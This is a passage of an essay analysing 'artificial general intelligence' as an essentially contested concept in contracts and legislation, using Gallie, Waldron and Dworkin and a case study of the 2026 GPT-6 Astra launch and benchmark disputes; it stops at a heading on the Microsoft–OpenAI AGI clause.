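# Artificial general intelligence as an essentially contested concept in contracts and law

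## Essentially contested concepts, vague words and legal triggers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that in some sense matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of tasks, but people have never agreed on what that sense is. For years the disagreement had no practical consequences, but then lawyers began writing the term into contracts and bills. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed an agreement under which Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. A later deal also made some of Amazon's funding for OpenAI depend on AGI. Legislators in the United States have drafted bills that attach duties and penalties to AGI or to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans across most or all cognitive tasks.

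People who draft or apply a contract or law that uses the term "artificial general intelligence" need to know why its meaning is unclear. They can resolve an ambiguity by choosing one meaning, and vagueness by drawing a line. Philosophers have described a third possibility, the essentially contested concept, where reasonable people continue to disagree about what a word properly requires. Choosing a meaning or drawing a line then only takes a side in the disagreement.

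### Gallie's argument

The name for this third possibility comes from *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a paper that the philosopher W. B. Gallie read to the Aristotelian Society in 1956. Gallie (1956) began with two remarks about a painting. If one person says "This picture is painted in oils" and another objects that the paint is tempera, both know what would make either of them right. But people arguing over "This picture is a work of art" may disagree about what a work of art is.

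Gallie thought that some endless disputes are genuine, because respectable arguments and evidence sustain them even though no argument can settle them. They arise over concepts "the proper use of which inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". Onlookers tend to attribute endless disputes to clashing interests or tastes that the stated reasons conceal or, when the disputants are philosophers, to some metaphysical affliction. Gallie accepted that this is often so.

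His model is an invented sport, something like skittles. Players bowl at a target, and each team builds its play around one aspect of bowling: speed, direction, height, swerve or spin. There are no points, judges or season, and the champions are the team that plays best. Each team has loyal supporters, and good play or loud applause can win over floating supporters. At any moment one team has the largest following, and everybody can admit that it is the "effective" champion. The other teams' supporters still sincerely call their own team the champions. They are competing both for the title and over what ought to earn it.

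Gallie drew seven conditions from the example:

1. The concept is appraisive. To call a team "the champions" is to credit it with something worth achieving.
2. The achievement is internally complex. Good bowling has several parts, even though spectators judge the play as a whole.
3. People can describe it in rival ways, by ranking the parts differently, and at the outset no ranking is absurd.
4. It is open, in that circumstances will change what counts as achieving it and nobody can say in advance how. A speed team on a slow alley might earn the title by showing what speed can do when everything is against it.
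5. Each party knows that others contest its use of the word, and has some grasp of their criteria. In Gallie's phrase, people use the word "both aggressively and defensively".
6. All the rival uses derive from an exemplar, a model whose authority every party accepts. In the sport, this is an earlier team, or a line of teams, whose play everyone regards as the way to play.
7. It is at least plausible that the continuing competition sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as anything could. The speed team would never have become so fast without trying to win supporters from the accuracy team.

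The first five conditions define an essentially contested concept. The exemplar and the fruitful competition instead justify continuing to use the word at all.

Gallie's real cases were art, democracy, social justice and the idea of a Christian life. For some people, democracy means above all the power of a majority to choose and remove governments. Others put equal access to political office first, or the continuous participation of citizens at every level. All can claim descent from a long tradition of revolts against inequality, and Gallie noted that many different movements say the French Revolution inspired them.

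Scientists share methods for choosing between rival hypotheses, and most theories are eventually rejected. Disputes over an essentially contested concept, by contrast, never end in what Gallie called "a definite or judicial knock-out". He still thought that reasons count in these disputes and that a change of mind can be more or less rational, even though nobody has a general principle for saying which use is best. In his example of competing teams, a wavering supporter of one team may change sides because another team's performance shows more clearly what was good about the exemplar all along. Supporters who don't switch can also feel the force of that performance.

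The requirement that the concept be appraisive matters here. Gallie thought that if a word only describes, ranking its features one way rather than another is pointless unless some method or piece of evidence calls for it. Van der Burg (2016), in *Law as a Second-Order Essentially Contested Concept*, concludes that purely descriptive concepts such as "tree" or "water" cannot be essentially contested.

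### Ambiguity, vagueness and contestability

Lawyers tend to call any troublesome word vague or ambiguous. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1994) distinguished ambiguity, vagueness and contestability in *Vagueness in law and language*, an article about the problems of meaning behind the American doctrine that a law can be void for vagueness.

An ambiguous word has two or more meanings, each clear enough by itself. "Coke", for example, is both a soft drink and a fuel made from coal. Anesa (2014), in *Defining Legal Vagueness*, found the word in a European Union directive on environmental assessment, in the entry "Coke ovens (dry coal distillation)", where it clearly means the fuel. Context usually shows which meaning is intended, but sometimes both remain possible. Adams Drafting's *In Contracts, Uncertainty Is Everywhere* describes an American case about generators that nobody had ever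 used, but that had already had an owner and had been damaged in bad storage. The question was whether they were "new", which in a contract of sale can mean "never used" or "fresh from the factory".

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. "Red" has one meaning, yet people hesitate over whether crimson and fuchsia count as red, even after a better look at the cloth. On Waldron's definition, a word is vague only if speakers attribute this indecision to the word's meaning rather than to gaps in their knowledge. In everyday speech, people also call a statement vague when it gives too little information. Soames (2010), in *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, recalls telling a benefits officer that his two children were both over 21. The officer called this too vague, because the insurance could in some circumstances cover children up to their 26th birthday. The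 officer needed more information about their ages, but "over 21" has a sharp boundary.

Gallie's paper gives a good everyday example of contestability. One person says of a man that he was a good husband. Another agrees that he was faithful, sober and hard-working and never raised his hand or his voice, "BUT ...". The two may know all the same facts about the marriage. Waldron's definition, quoted in Pennanen's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (2021), has three parts: there are at least two plausible accounts of what the word means; the word carries some evaluative force, so that applying it commends or condemns; and as a result people have a history of using it to stand for rival standards. "Good husband" easily meets this definition, but "red" does not because it lacks the evaluative force.

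Ambiguity, vagueness and contestability overlap. Gallie noted in a footnote that an essentially contested concept is initially ambiguous, since people have different descriptions of the achievement in mind, and persistently vague, since one proper use of it doesn't reliably show what the next will be. Waldron thought that an ambiguity can turn into contestability once something moral or political seems to depend on the proper meaning. Money alone would not be enough, at least on his definition, so "new" in the generator case would still have been merely ambiguous even if the parties had had a fortune at stake.

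Drafters have to handle ambiguous, vague and contestable words differently. They can remove an ambiguity by stating which sense they intend. They can give a vague word a more or less arbitrary line, and few people will feel wronged by exactly where it falls. But any line drawn through a contestable word favors one party's standard over another's, so the losing party will have a reasoned complaint.

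### Concept and conception

The usual way of putting Gallie's point about rival descriptions is now the distinction between a concept and a conception, which the philosopher John Rawls introduced and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made popular. The disputants share a concept, and a conception is one party's account of what that concept requires, or in van der Burg's words, "an elaborate interpretation of a concept".

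Dworkin explained the distinction between a concept and a conception with the example of a father who tells his children not to treat other people unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to situations he never thought of, and he is ready to admit that something he considered fair was unfair if one of them persuades him. None of this changes the instruction, because he gave them the concept of fairness and left them to work out a conception. If he had told them to settle every hard case by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian ethics, he would have given them a conception, and they could have followed it without asking whether it was fair.

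Anyone drafting a contract or a statute has the same choice. They can write only "AGI", which names the concept but leaves people to argue for a particular conception of it later, or they can write a test that fixes a conception now.

Dworkin and Gallie disagreed on a point that affects what a judge can do with the bare concept. Dworkin held that one conception may be better than its rivals, so a legal question can have a right answer even when lawyers dispute it. Gallie thought it impossible to find a general principle for ranking the rivals. A judge who agrees with Dworkin can look for the right answer, while one who agrees with Gallie can still choose for good reasons but has no ground to expect that the losing side will ever have to accept them.

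### Doubts about the thesis

Gallie anticipated the most obvious objection, that the supporters may be confused. If one team is trying to bowl fast and another is trying to bowl straight, they have different aims and look like rivals only because their supporters share the word "champions". Giving each aim its own name would end the dispute. Gallie conceded that his first five conditions cannot rule this out, so he added the exemplar. If each team learned its style by imitating and adapting the same model, and each still accepts the model's authority, they are disagreeing about the same game.

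The legal theorist Kenneth Ehrenberg makes a more recent version of the objection, proposing that contested concepts be separated into parts. Van der Burg illustrates the idea with "law", which might consist of a neutrally describable system of rules and an orientation towards the value of legality. Only legality would then be contested. Van der Burg accepts the logic but doubts that it will end many quarrels, because the two camps often disagree about whether the concept can be separated in this way. That seems right for law, where the camps are old and know each other's arguments well. But it doesn't justify skipping the exercise for a newer word, whose parts nobody may yet have tried to separate.

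Gallie admitted that the exemplar condition does not apply directly to art, which has had many independent traditions, and for democracy he settled for a vague tradition, or perhaps several similar ones. Many later theorists leave the condition out, van der Burg explicitly. But Gallie used the exemplar to answer the charge of confusion, so anyone who drops it needs another answer. One possible answer, based on Dworkin's account, is that people share a concept if they agree on a good number of standard cases and use them as benchmarks for testing the controversial ones. This is a weaker requirement than a founding model, and one can check it by putting cases to the disputants.

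The political theorist Terence Ball objected to the word "essentially" on the grounds that a list of past disagreements, however long, proves only that people have disagreed, not that they must. Pennanen replies that nobody, Gallie included, argues from the record of disputes, and that the case for essential contestedness rests on features of the concept that leave it open to dispute. Many writers therefore prefer to say "essentially contestable", and Ball later accepted, as a friendly amendment, Andrew Mason's formula that political concepts are essentially contestable but only contingently contested. Ruth Zimmerling offers a still weaker reading, on which such concepts are just especially prone to contest and nobody can ever rule out a new dispute.

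Ball's warning does apply to a good deal of legal writing. Waldron complained that legal scholars often use Gallie's term to mean little more than "very hotly contested, with no resolution in sight". The intensity and length of a dispute are poor evidence that a concept is essentially contested, since a dispute can last for decades because the parties talk past each other or because each is paid to continue it.

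Pennanen's book-length study, the most detailed treatment of the debate so far, criticizes the usual reading of Gallie, which holds that certain concepts have a special inner structure that generates the disputes. Pennanen examines the proposed structures and finds none that could guarantee this result. He concludes that no concept is essentially contested merely because of the concept it is. Essential contestedness depends instead on how people use a concept. They face a significant human problem together, each offers a way of using the word as the best solution, and each tries to persuade the rest. On this account the disputants need not even have exactly the same concept, which considerably weakens the confusion objection.

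It also means that the same word can be essentially contested in one setting and not in another. If Pennanen is right, a word that philosophers dispute in a seminar may cause no such dispute in a payment clause. To tell whether a word is essentially contested, readers would have to look at who is using it and for what purpose, whereas Gallie's readers had hoped that examining the concept would be enough.

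### Triggers, rules and standards

A trigger is a condition in a contract or law that, when met, starts, ends or changes someone's rights or duties. One example is the 26th birthday in Soames's insurance plan. The insurer and the employee can both work out the date years ahead, without having to judge the value or purpose of birthdays.

The birthday is also an example of a rule. A rule sets its test in advance, as a speed limit of 50 km/h does, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves the judgement until afterwards. People know what a speed limit allows, but it will forbid some harmless driving on an empty road and allow some dangerous driving in fog. A court applying a standard can take the fog into account, but drivers learn only later whether the court agrees that their speed was reasonable.

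Rules still leave some unclear cases. Anesa repeats an example from Timothy Endicott, a philosopher of law, about an Ontario regulation that forbade people to take a bullfrog unless its tibia was at least five centimetres long. Endicott asked about a frog with one long tibia and one short one, and about a curved tibia that measures four centimetres with a ruler and six with a tape. Most hunters would never meet such a frog, whereas people can disagree even in ordinary cases about a phrase like "reasonable time-frames", which Anesa finds in the European directive and counts as contestable.

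Waldron (2011), in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, argues that standards do guide people, by requiring them to work out what kind of action suits the circumstances, and that this respects their capacity for agency as much as a rule does. But Waldron (2016), in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, holds that value words in law work best where there is good reason to expect that the people who must obey a norm will apply it as officials and judges later do. There is little reason to expect this of two companies with billions at stake on opposite sides of a clause. Each has a financial motive to adopt the conception that benefits it, and can do so in good faith if the word really is contestable.

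The usual defence against a vague or contested word is to define it. A legal definition stipulates what a word will mean, whereas a dictionary reports how people use the word and can be wrong about that. When a directive defines "project" in a list that begins "For the purposes of this Directive", the legislature's authority makes that meaning binding, even if nobody finds it natural. In a contract, the parties' consent makes the definition binding between them.

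Law can use contested words by stipulating what they cover. *Of contestation and magic* (2026), from the newsletter AI, Law, and Otter Things, gives the example of a government that runs a basic income scheme for artists and has to decide whether people who make videogames qualify. Whether it includes or excludes them, it decides on grounds outside the concept of art, such as the budget or the purpose of the scheme. The stipulation can be unwise or unfair, but it is not a mistake about art, and critics may go on debating whether videogames are art while the government makes the payments.

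The dispute in Gallie's sport is endless largely because the sport has no officials, but a court has to give judgment. If a contract leaves its trigger undefined, a judge or an arbitrator will eventually decide whether the condition has been met, and the decision will bind the parties even if it persuades neither.

A definition protects against this only to the extent that its terms are clearer than the word they replace. The political theorist William Connolly observed that the criteria for applying a contested concept are often as complex and open as the concept itself. If a clause defined AGI as AI that can do most valuable human work, the parties could still disagree about what "most" and "valuable" mean and whose work counts.

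## Is AGI essentially contested? The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate ordinary software through the screen, as an office worker does. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Days earlier, chief executive Sam Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails 'new era of artificial general intelligence' with Astra model release*. Altman made the remark on a podcast and, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), still suggested that AGI was "sort of" here. At least a year earlier, Fortune (2025) had quoted him calling it "not a super-useful term".

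Brockman hedged on whether Astra was AGI. He told reporters "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The technology writer M.G. Siegler, who quotes this exchange, concluded that Brockman was treating AGI as a marketing term and saw no downside for the company in doing so (*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman was unsure whether the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

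Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies OpenAI with chips, posted "AGI has arrived" on September 6. Hours later Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester reported the exchange in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, which sided with Huang on the main point. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said no definition was stable enough to judge by. The AGI Society, which runs the field's conference and journal, found in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test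 or a threshold.

Hardly any of the dispute was about what Astra can do. The main test results were public, and Marcus (2026) thought in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model looked like a genuine advance.

### Five kinds of definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter uses the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It is not yet clear whether Astra meets this definition. To find out, someone would have to compare the model with the people now paid to do that work, across most of the economy. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only parts of this comparison, including scores of 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks. EconoTimes (2026) pointed out that OpenAI gave no result on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks. The independent tester Artificial Analysis found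 Astra better than its predecessor at long pieces of knowledge work but worse on a benchmark weighted by economic value.

The charter's definition is also easy to misquote. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, gave OpenAI's old definition as a system that does all economically valuable work as well as or better than humans. That is stricter than the charter because it requires all such work, and looser because it accepts performance equal to that of humans. OpenAI also has a second definition, AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Johnson responded to it by asking which humans, at what, and with which tools.

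In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI. It grades systems separately on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. The researchers placed the leading language models of the time at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and reserved "Competent AGI" for systems closer to what most people had meant by AGI. The scale measures results regardless of how a system achieves them, and it excludes physical tasks. Astra's place on it depends heavily on which tasks an assessor includes, because the model scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

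A third approach borrows from the testing of human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones and underlies most modern individual intelligence tests. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted human tests for machines across ten broad domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and added up the results. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with results that varied widely across domains. Both models had extensive knowledge, but neither could store new long-term memories properly. These scores predate Astra by almost a year, so they are weak evidence about it, but applying the definition does reveal a failing that a high average score on office work could hide.

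François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, measures how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it. He gives little weight to excellent performance that took enormous amounts of training. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, therefore defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that people can, as efficiently as they do. Its third test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. About 500 members of the public tried the games first. The foundation set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it.

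Astra's score on this test depends on the harness, the software around the model that controls which tools it can use and what information it keeps between requests. In ARC Prize's standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes it writes, Astra scored 62.7%. It scored 99.9% in a second harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also shows that Astra reached 96.7% in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result in the first. At maximum effort in the second harness, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

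OpenAI's launch page shows the 99.9%, with a footnote on the harness, next to 7.8% for the company's previous model. Forlini reported 99.9% and 66%. The 66% came from a post by Chollet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and ARC Prize's published table has 62.7%. The same article notes that the previous model's 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large increase.

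Either score is defensible. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But people who play the games remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, and any developer can use the features behind the higher score. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It declined to call Astra AGI based on either one. When it launched the test, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games, unlike the world, have fixed rules and goals. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

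Johnson declines to say yes or no, an answer that belongs to a fifth family. On this view, each test shows how well Astra did on that test, and there is no further fact about whether it has crossed into another category. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compared this family with the others by applying each to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed only if one counted task performance alone. It failed under the DeepMind scale, the psychometric definition and Chollet's definition, and the economic definition left it undecided. Astra has since changed the evidence on skill acquisition considerably, but the definitions still measure different things.

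### Gallie's conditions, applied to AGI

Aguilera Briones thinks that AGI fits several of Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept but leaves open whether it fits them all. The first condition is that the word give credit for an achievement. "AGI" did so in the September debate, where Brockman and Huang announced a milestone and their critics objected that nobody had earned it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) explains that the word gives credit because intelligence is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. Many people dread AGI, and they may regard it as an achievement but hardly as one worth having. Still, it would be odd to deny Astra the title only because the title is frightening, and none of the critics did. The condition therefore holds for the public debate, but it is much less clear whether the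 word commends anything in a payment clause.

The second and third conditions are the easiest to grant: the achievement has several parts, and people can reasonably rank them differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford wrote in 2023 that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, although the models were bad at arithmetic and often got facts wrong. Marcus regards arithmetical and logical reasoning as necessary, and neither ranking is absurd.

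Gallie also required the concept to be open, meaning that new circumstances can change what counts as the achievement. The retirement of old tests is weaker evidence of openness than it seems, though people often cite it. ARC Prize has replaced its test twice, but a better test can still measure the same definition of AGI. There is better evidence from DeepMind, whose researchers were willing to revise their definition if scientists learned to look inside the models and judge how they work. I think this is just enough to meet Gallie's condition.

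The fifth condition, mutual recognition, requires each side to know that others contest its use of the word and to have some grasp of their criteria. The researchers meet this condition. Walsh, for example, could say exactly what ARC-AGI-3 measures and why he thought it covered only part of AGI. Brockman knew that others would disagree but did not engage with their criteria, and neither did Huang in his three-word statement. Many other people who use the word do not know that its meaning is disputed. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "illusion of consensus", in which the word has become so familiar that people assume they mean the same thing by it.

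Gallie's last condition was that the competition plausibly improves the achievement, and some of the competition over AGI has done so. ARC Prize had predicted that machines would still need more actions than people to learn a new game. Astra's results refuted that prediction and showed something about how these models learn. But Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue that the pursuit of AGI makes science worse, because it rewards high scores on benchmarks that are poor predictors of real performance. After the Astra launch, OpenAI changed five of the figures on its page, and two Stanford researchers accused the industry of re-running tests until the scores improve. The dispute still meets Gallie's condition, but only because he set a low standard by requiring that improvement be plausible.

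### Is the human mind a shared exemplar?

Gallie's requirement of an exemplar is harder for AGI to meet. He needed an exemplar to show that the rival teams in his sports analogy were playing the same game. If AGI has none, the people arguing about it may be using the same term for different things.

The obvious candidate is the human mind, the only general intelligence that everybody accepts as one. Nearly every definition mentions it. OpenAI's charter refers to humans at work, Hendrycks and colleagues to the well-educated adult, and Chollet to the human learner. The parties also appeal to humans in their arguments, as Gallie's supporters appeal to the old champions. Walsh brought up the eight-year-old. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, the AI researcher Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet, and would learn better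 than people do from far less reading. Each side picks out a different human strength, which fits Gallie's account because his teams did the same with speed and accuracy.

But some definitions of AGI use humans only as a measure, much as engineers rate engines in horsepower without modelling them on horses. The charter requires a machine to beat humans at most paid work, which the machine could do by methods that have nothing in common with theirs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further and denies that a machine needs general intelligence or humanlike thinking to match human intelligence. He compares machines with the combined intellectual capability of humanity as well as with a single person. Ben Goertzel, who helped to launch the term, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point".

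The history of the term supports Goertzel. In 2002 he and a colleague needed a title for a book on powerful AI with broad capabilities, and the researcher Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence", a phrase Mark Gubrud had used in 1997. They meant to contrast it with narrow AI, programs that did one thing in one setting. People could learn from this contrast what to avoid, but it didn't give them a model to imitate. Agüera y Arcas still uses the term in roughly this sense. He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, so he considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models barely articulate but general. He therefore thinks AGI arrived with those models.

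Other people started by imagining what such a machine could do. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* cites Marvin Minsky's 1970 forecast that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It also describes the "coffee test", in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make coffee. DeepMind's scale would not count physical tasks such as making coffee or greasing a car.

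AGI does better on Dworkin's weaker requirement, agreement on a good number of standard cases. Everyone in the dispute would deny that a chess program is AGI, and almost everyone would accept that a machine is AGI if it could learn and do anything a person can, as quickly and as cheaply. But people also agree on the clear cases of "red" and "tall", so such agreement can't by itself distinguish a contested concept from a vague one.

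On the whole, one group of disputants, including Chollet, Bach and the psychometric researchers, treats the human mind as a real exemplar, but its members disagree about what is most important in human intelligence. Those who define AGI by economic output use the human mind as a unit of measurement, and Agüera y Arcas hardly needs it. AGI as a whole therefore doesn't meet Gallie's strict condition, although within the first group it comes close to being an essentially contested concept.

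### Rival diagnoses

People who regard AGI as essentially contested can lose the argument about the exemplar and still hold their position. Aguilera Briones needs only the prediction that further evidence about capabilities will not end the disagreement, because the definitions embody different views of what is worth achieving. The autumn of 2026 was a fair test of that prediction. The models improved enormously on a benchmark with "AGI" in its name, and the foundation behind it responded by looking for harder questions.

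Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart make a related argument without relying on Gallie. Intelligence is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, and which technologies are worth building is also a question of values, so any definition of AGI involves value judgments about both. OpenAI's charter ranks paid work above unpaid work, and definitions that leave out physical tasks rank mental work above manual work. Defining intelligence as skill at reaching given goals leaves out the ability to question those goals, which some people might want in a machine and others would not. Even DeepMind's researchers, who wanted a neutral common language, hoped to use one scale both to assess risks and to measure progress, and the best scale for one may not be the best for the other.

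This explains convincingly how people choose definitions, but it doesn't follow that the disagreement must be endless. "Healthy" is a thick concept too, and doctors agree about most patients. Once people have settled on a test, whether Astra passes is a question of fact, whatever values went into choosing the test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't consider it a defect for a topic to be contested, and they cite work on privacy, where disagreement helps the concept adapt to new technology. They object that researchers present a choice between values as a technical matter, and they would prefer several specific goals to one called AGI.

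A more deflating diagnosis is that "AGI" names several different concepts. Aguilera Briones, comparing the DeepMind, psychometric and Chollet approaches, writes: "These are not three estimates of one quantity. They are three quantities." Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious. If so, much of the September dispute resembles an argument over whether the generators in the last section were "new", and the parties could settle it by saying which sense they meant. But they often do say, and still argue that their sense deserves the name, which is a difficulty for this diagnosis.

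Brockman's remarks suggest that the term AGI is merely vague. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and told reporters that it had come in bits and pieces, though he had once expected one big moment. A child becomes tall without having a first tall day, and machines might become generally intelligent in the same way. Vagueness explains why nobody can name the date. But if the term were only vague, people who disagree about the threshold would still agree on which of two systems is closer to it. On OpenAI's own page, Astra beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics by 97.6% to 87.8%, but loses on Humanity's Last Exam, a test across many academic subjects, by 57.2% to 65.0%. Which model is closer to AGI depends on how one weighs the two results, so the disagreement is about more than where to set the threshold.

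The harshest diagnosis is in *The Myth of AGI* (2025), where the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender call the term a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring abundance, and argue that it helps executives raise money and avoid accountability. They observe that definitions vary to suit the people offering them. The events of September fit this account. OpenAI's chief executive dismissed the word, its president used it to launch a product days later, and a supplier of its chips also used it without defining it. Self-interest can explain why executives use the word, but not why Chollet and Hendrycks define it differently, or why Goertzel was using it when, as he recalls, people took you for "a nutcase" if you talked about thinking machines. Forrester sees self-serving definitions on the other side as well, and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by turning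 from the psychometric definition, which Marcus helped to write, to ten hard tasks from a bet. The dates count against this accusation, since Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage fixed the ten tasks at the end of 2024, before the definition appeared.

### Dropping the word

The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a test for telling verbal disputes from substantive ones. The parties stop using the disputed word and try to state their disagreement without it. If they find a sentence they still disagree about, and it was part of the original dispute, the dispute was not merely verbal. If the word is being used in two senses, they can also give each sense its own label and see whether they still disagree.

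Agüera y Arcas and Bach could settle most of their dispute about whether AGI has arrived if they used "open-ended" for a machine that accepts an unlimited range of requests and "efficient" for one that learns from as little material as a person does. Agüera y Arcas could then agree that today's models are not efficient, and Bach that they are open-ended. They might still disagree about which property researchers should prioritize.

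More substantive disagreement remains between Walsh and Brockman. People can check the claim that "Astra can do everything an eight-year-old can do with a computer", and the two might well predict different results. Marcus predicts many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. These are ordinary disagreements, and testing will narrow them.

Little of Huang's claim can be restated without the term "AGI", because he never said what had arrived. Marcus's complaint about it doesn't depend on the term. He accused Huang of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", and who has the authority to announce such a milestone is a real question even if both men agree on every fact about Astra. Johnson's objection to the charter can also be stated without the term. She asked why economic value should set the threshold at all when it leaves out care, responsibility and ethical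 judgement.

The dispute over Astra is partly verbal and partly about open factual questions, with a smaller part about values and authority. The verbal part seems to be the largest. This supports the view that "AGI" names several vague concepts, and that people also contest which one deserves the name. That contest is strongest in public debate and legislation. Between two companies, it may be only a contest over money, which does not make a word contestable on Waldron's definition.

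Chalmers's test requires both sides to drop the disputed word, which is harder in law than in philosophy. Once two companies have signed a contract containing the word, they can drop it only if both consent, and by then one of them usually has a reason to refuse. They may agree about everything Astra can do and still have to argue over whether it is "AGI", because the payment depends on that word. It is therefore better to apply the test before signing.

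### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

If the problem is ambiguity, drafters can solve it by choosing one sense of AGI and defining it in detail. Under a clause that required "90% on ARC-AGI-3", one party could have said on September 3 that Astra had passed and the other that it had failed, each citing an official score. The clause would have to specify the harness, the version of the test and who runs it. It should also specify whether one model has to do everything. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, a more capable internal model generated the proposed proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. The AGI Society points out that Astra can't necessarily do alone what several systems can do together.

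A contract can address vagueness by setting a threshold, but a threshold for AI can go out of date very quickly. OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8% in July 2026, when 90% would have looked like a demanding threshold. Two months later Astra had scored above 90% in one of the two harnesses, and the foundation that wrote the test still didn't think the result was evidence of AGI. Drafters who fear this can use a presumption instead. The clause would treat AGI as reached above a certain score unless the other side proves otherwise, and as not reached below a lower score. Someone would then have to judge only the cases in between.

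When the concept is contested, any definition favors one conception of it, so negotiators should expect to make or receive concessions over the wording. If the parties can't agree on a conception, they have to agree on who decides. A labor economist would probably look for evidence that Astra replaces workers, while Chollet would look at how it learns, so the choice of expert determines much of the verdict. The parties can reduce this problem by appointing a mixed panel, excluding people with a stake in the result and requiring written reasons. If Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right about values, legislators also have a duty to say openly what their definition is for, because a test designed to catch dangerous systems may not resemble one designed to recognize progress.

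If Hanna and Bender are right, the sensible course is to leave the term "AGI" out of the contract. Parties worried about revenue, a particular capability or the loss of a license can write the clause about that instead.

An AGI clause will usually have more than one of these problems, so the order in which drafters address them matters. They should first separate the senses of "AGI", then draw a line or set a presumption within the sense they have chosen, and leave the panel only what they still can't agree on. A panel given only the word "AGI" has to do all of this itself, when money is already at stake.

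## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon's funding milestone

From July 2019 to April 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended in some way on AGI. In that time the companies tried most of the remedies described in the last section. They started with a definition of AGI, reportedly added a dollar figure, then agreed to let a panel of experts decide whether AGI had been reached, and finally replaced the AGI condition with dates.

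Many details of the deal come from internal documents made public in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its leaders and Microsoft. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued over its turn from charity to business. Much of the rest comes from the companies' announcements. The main source for the 2023 terms is the technology news site The Information, which drew on papers that OpenAI had given to investors. Neither company's announcements explain why it wanted particular terms, so any account of their motives is an inference from what each stood to gain.

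### 2019: AGI outside the license

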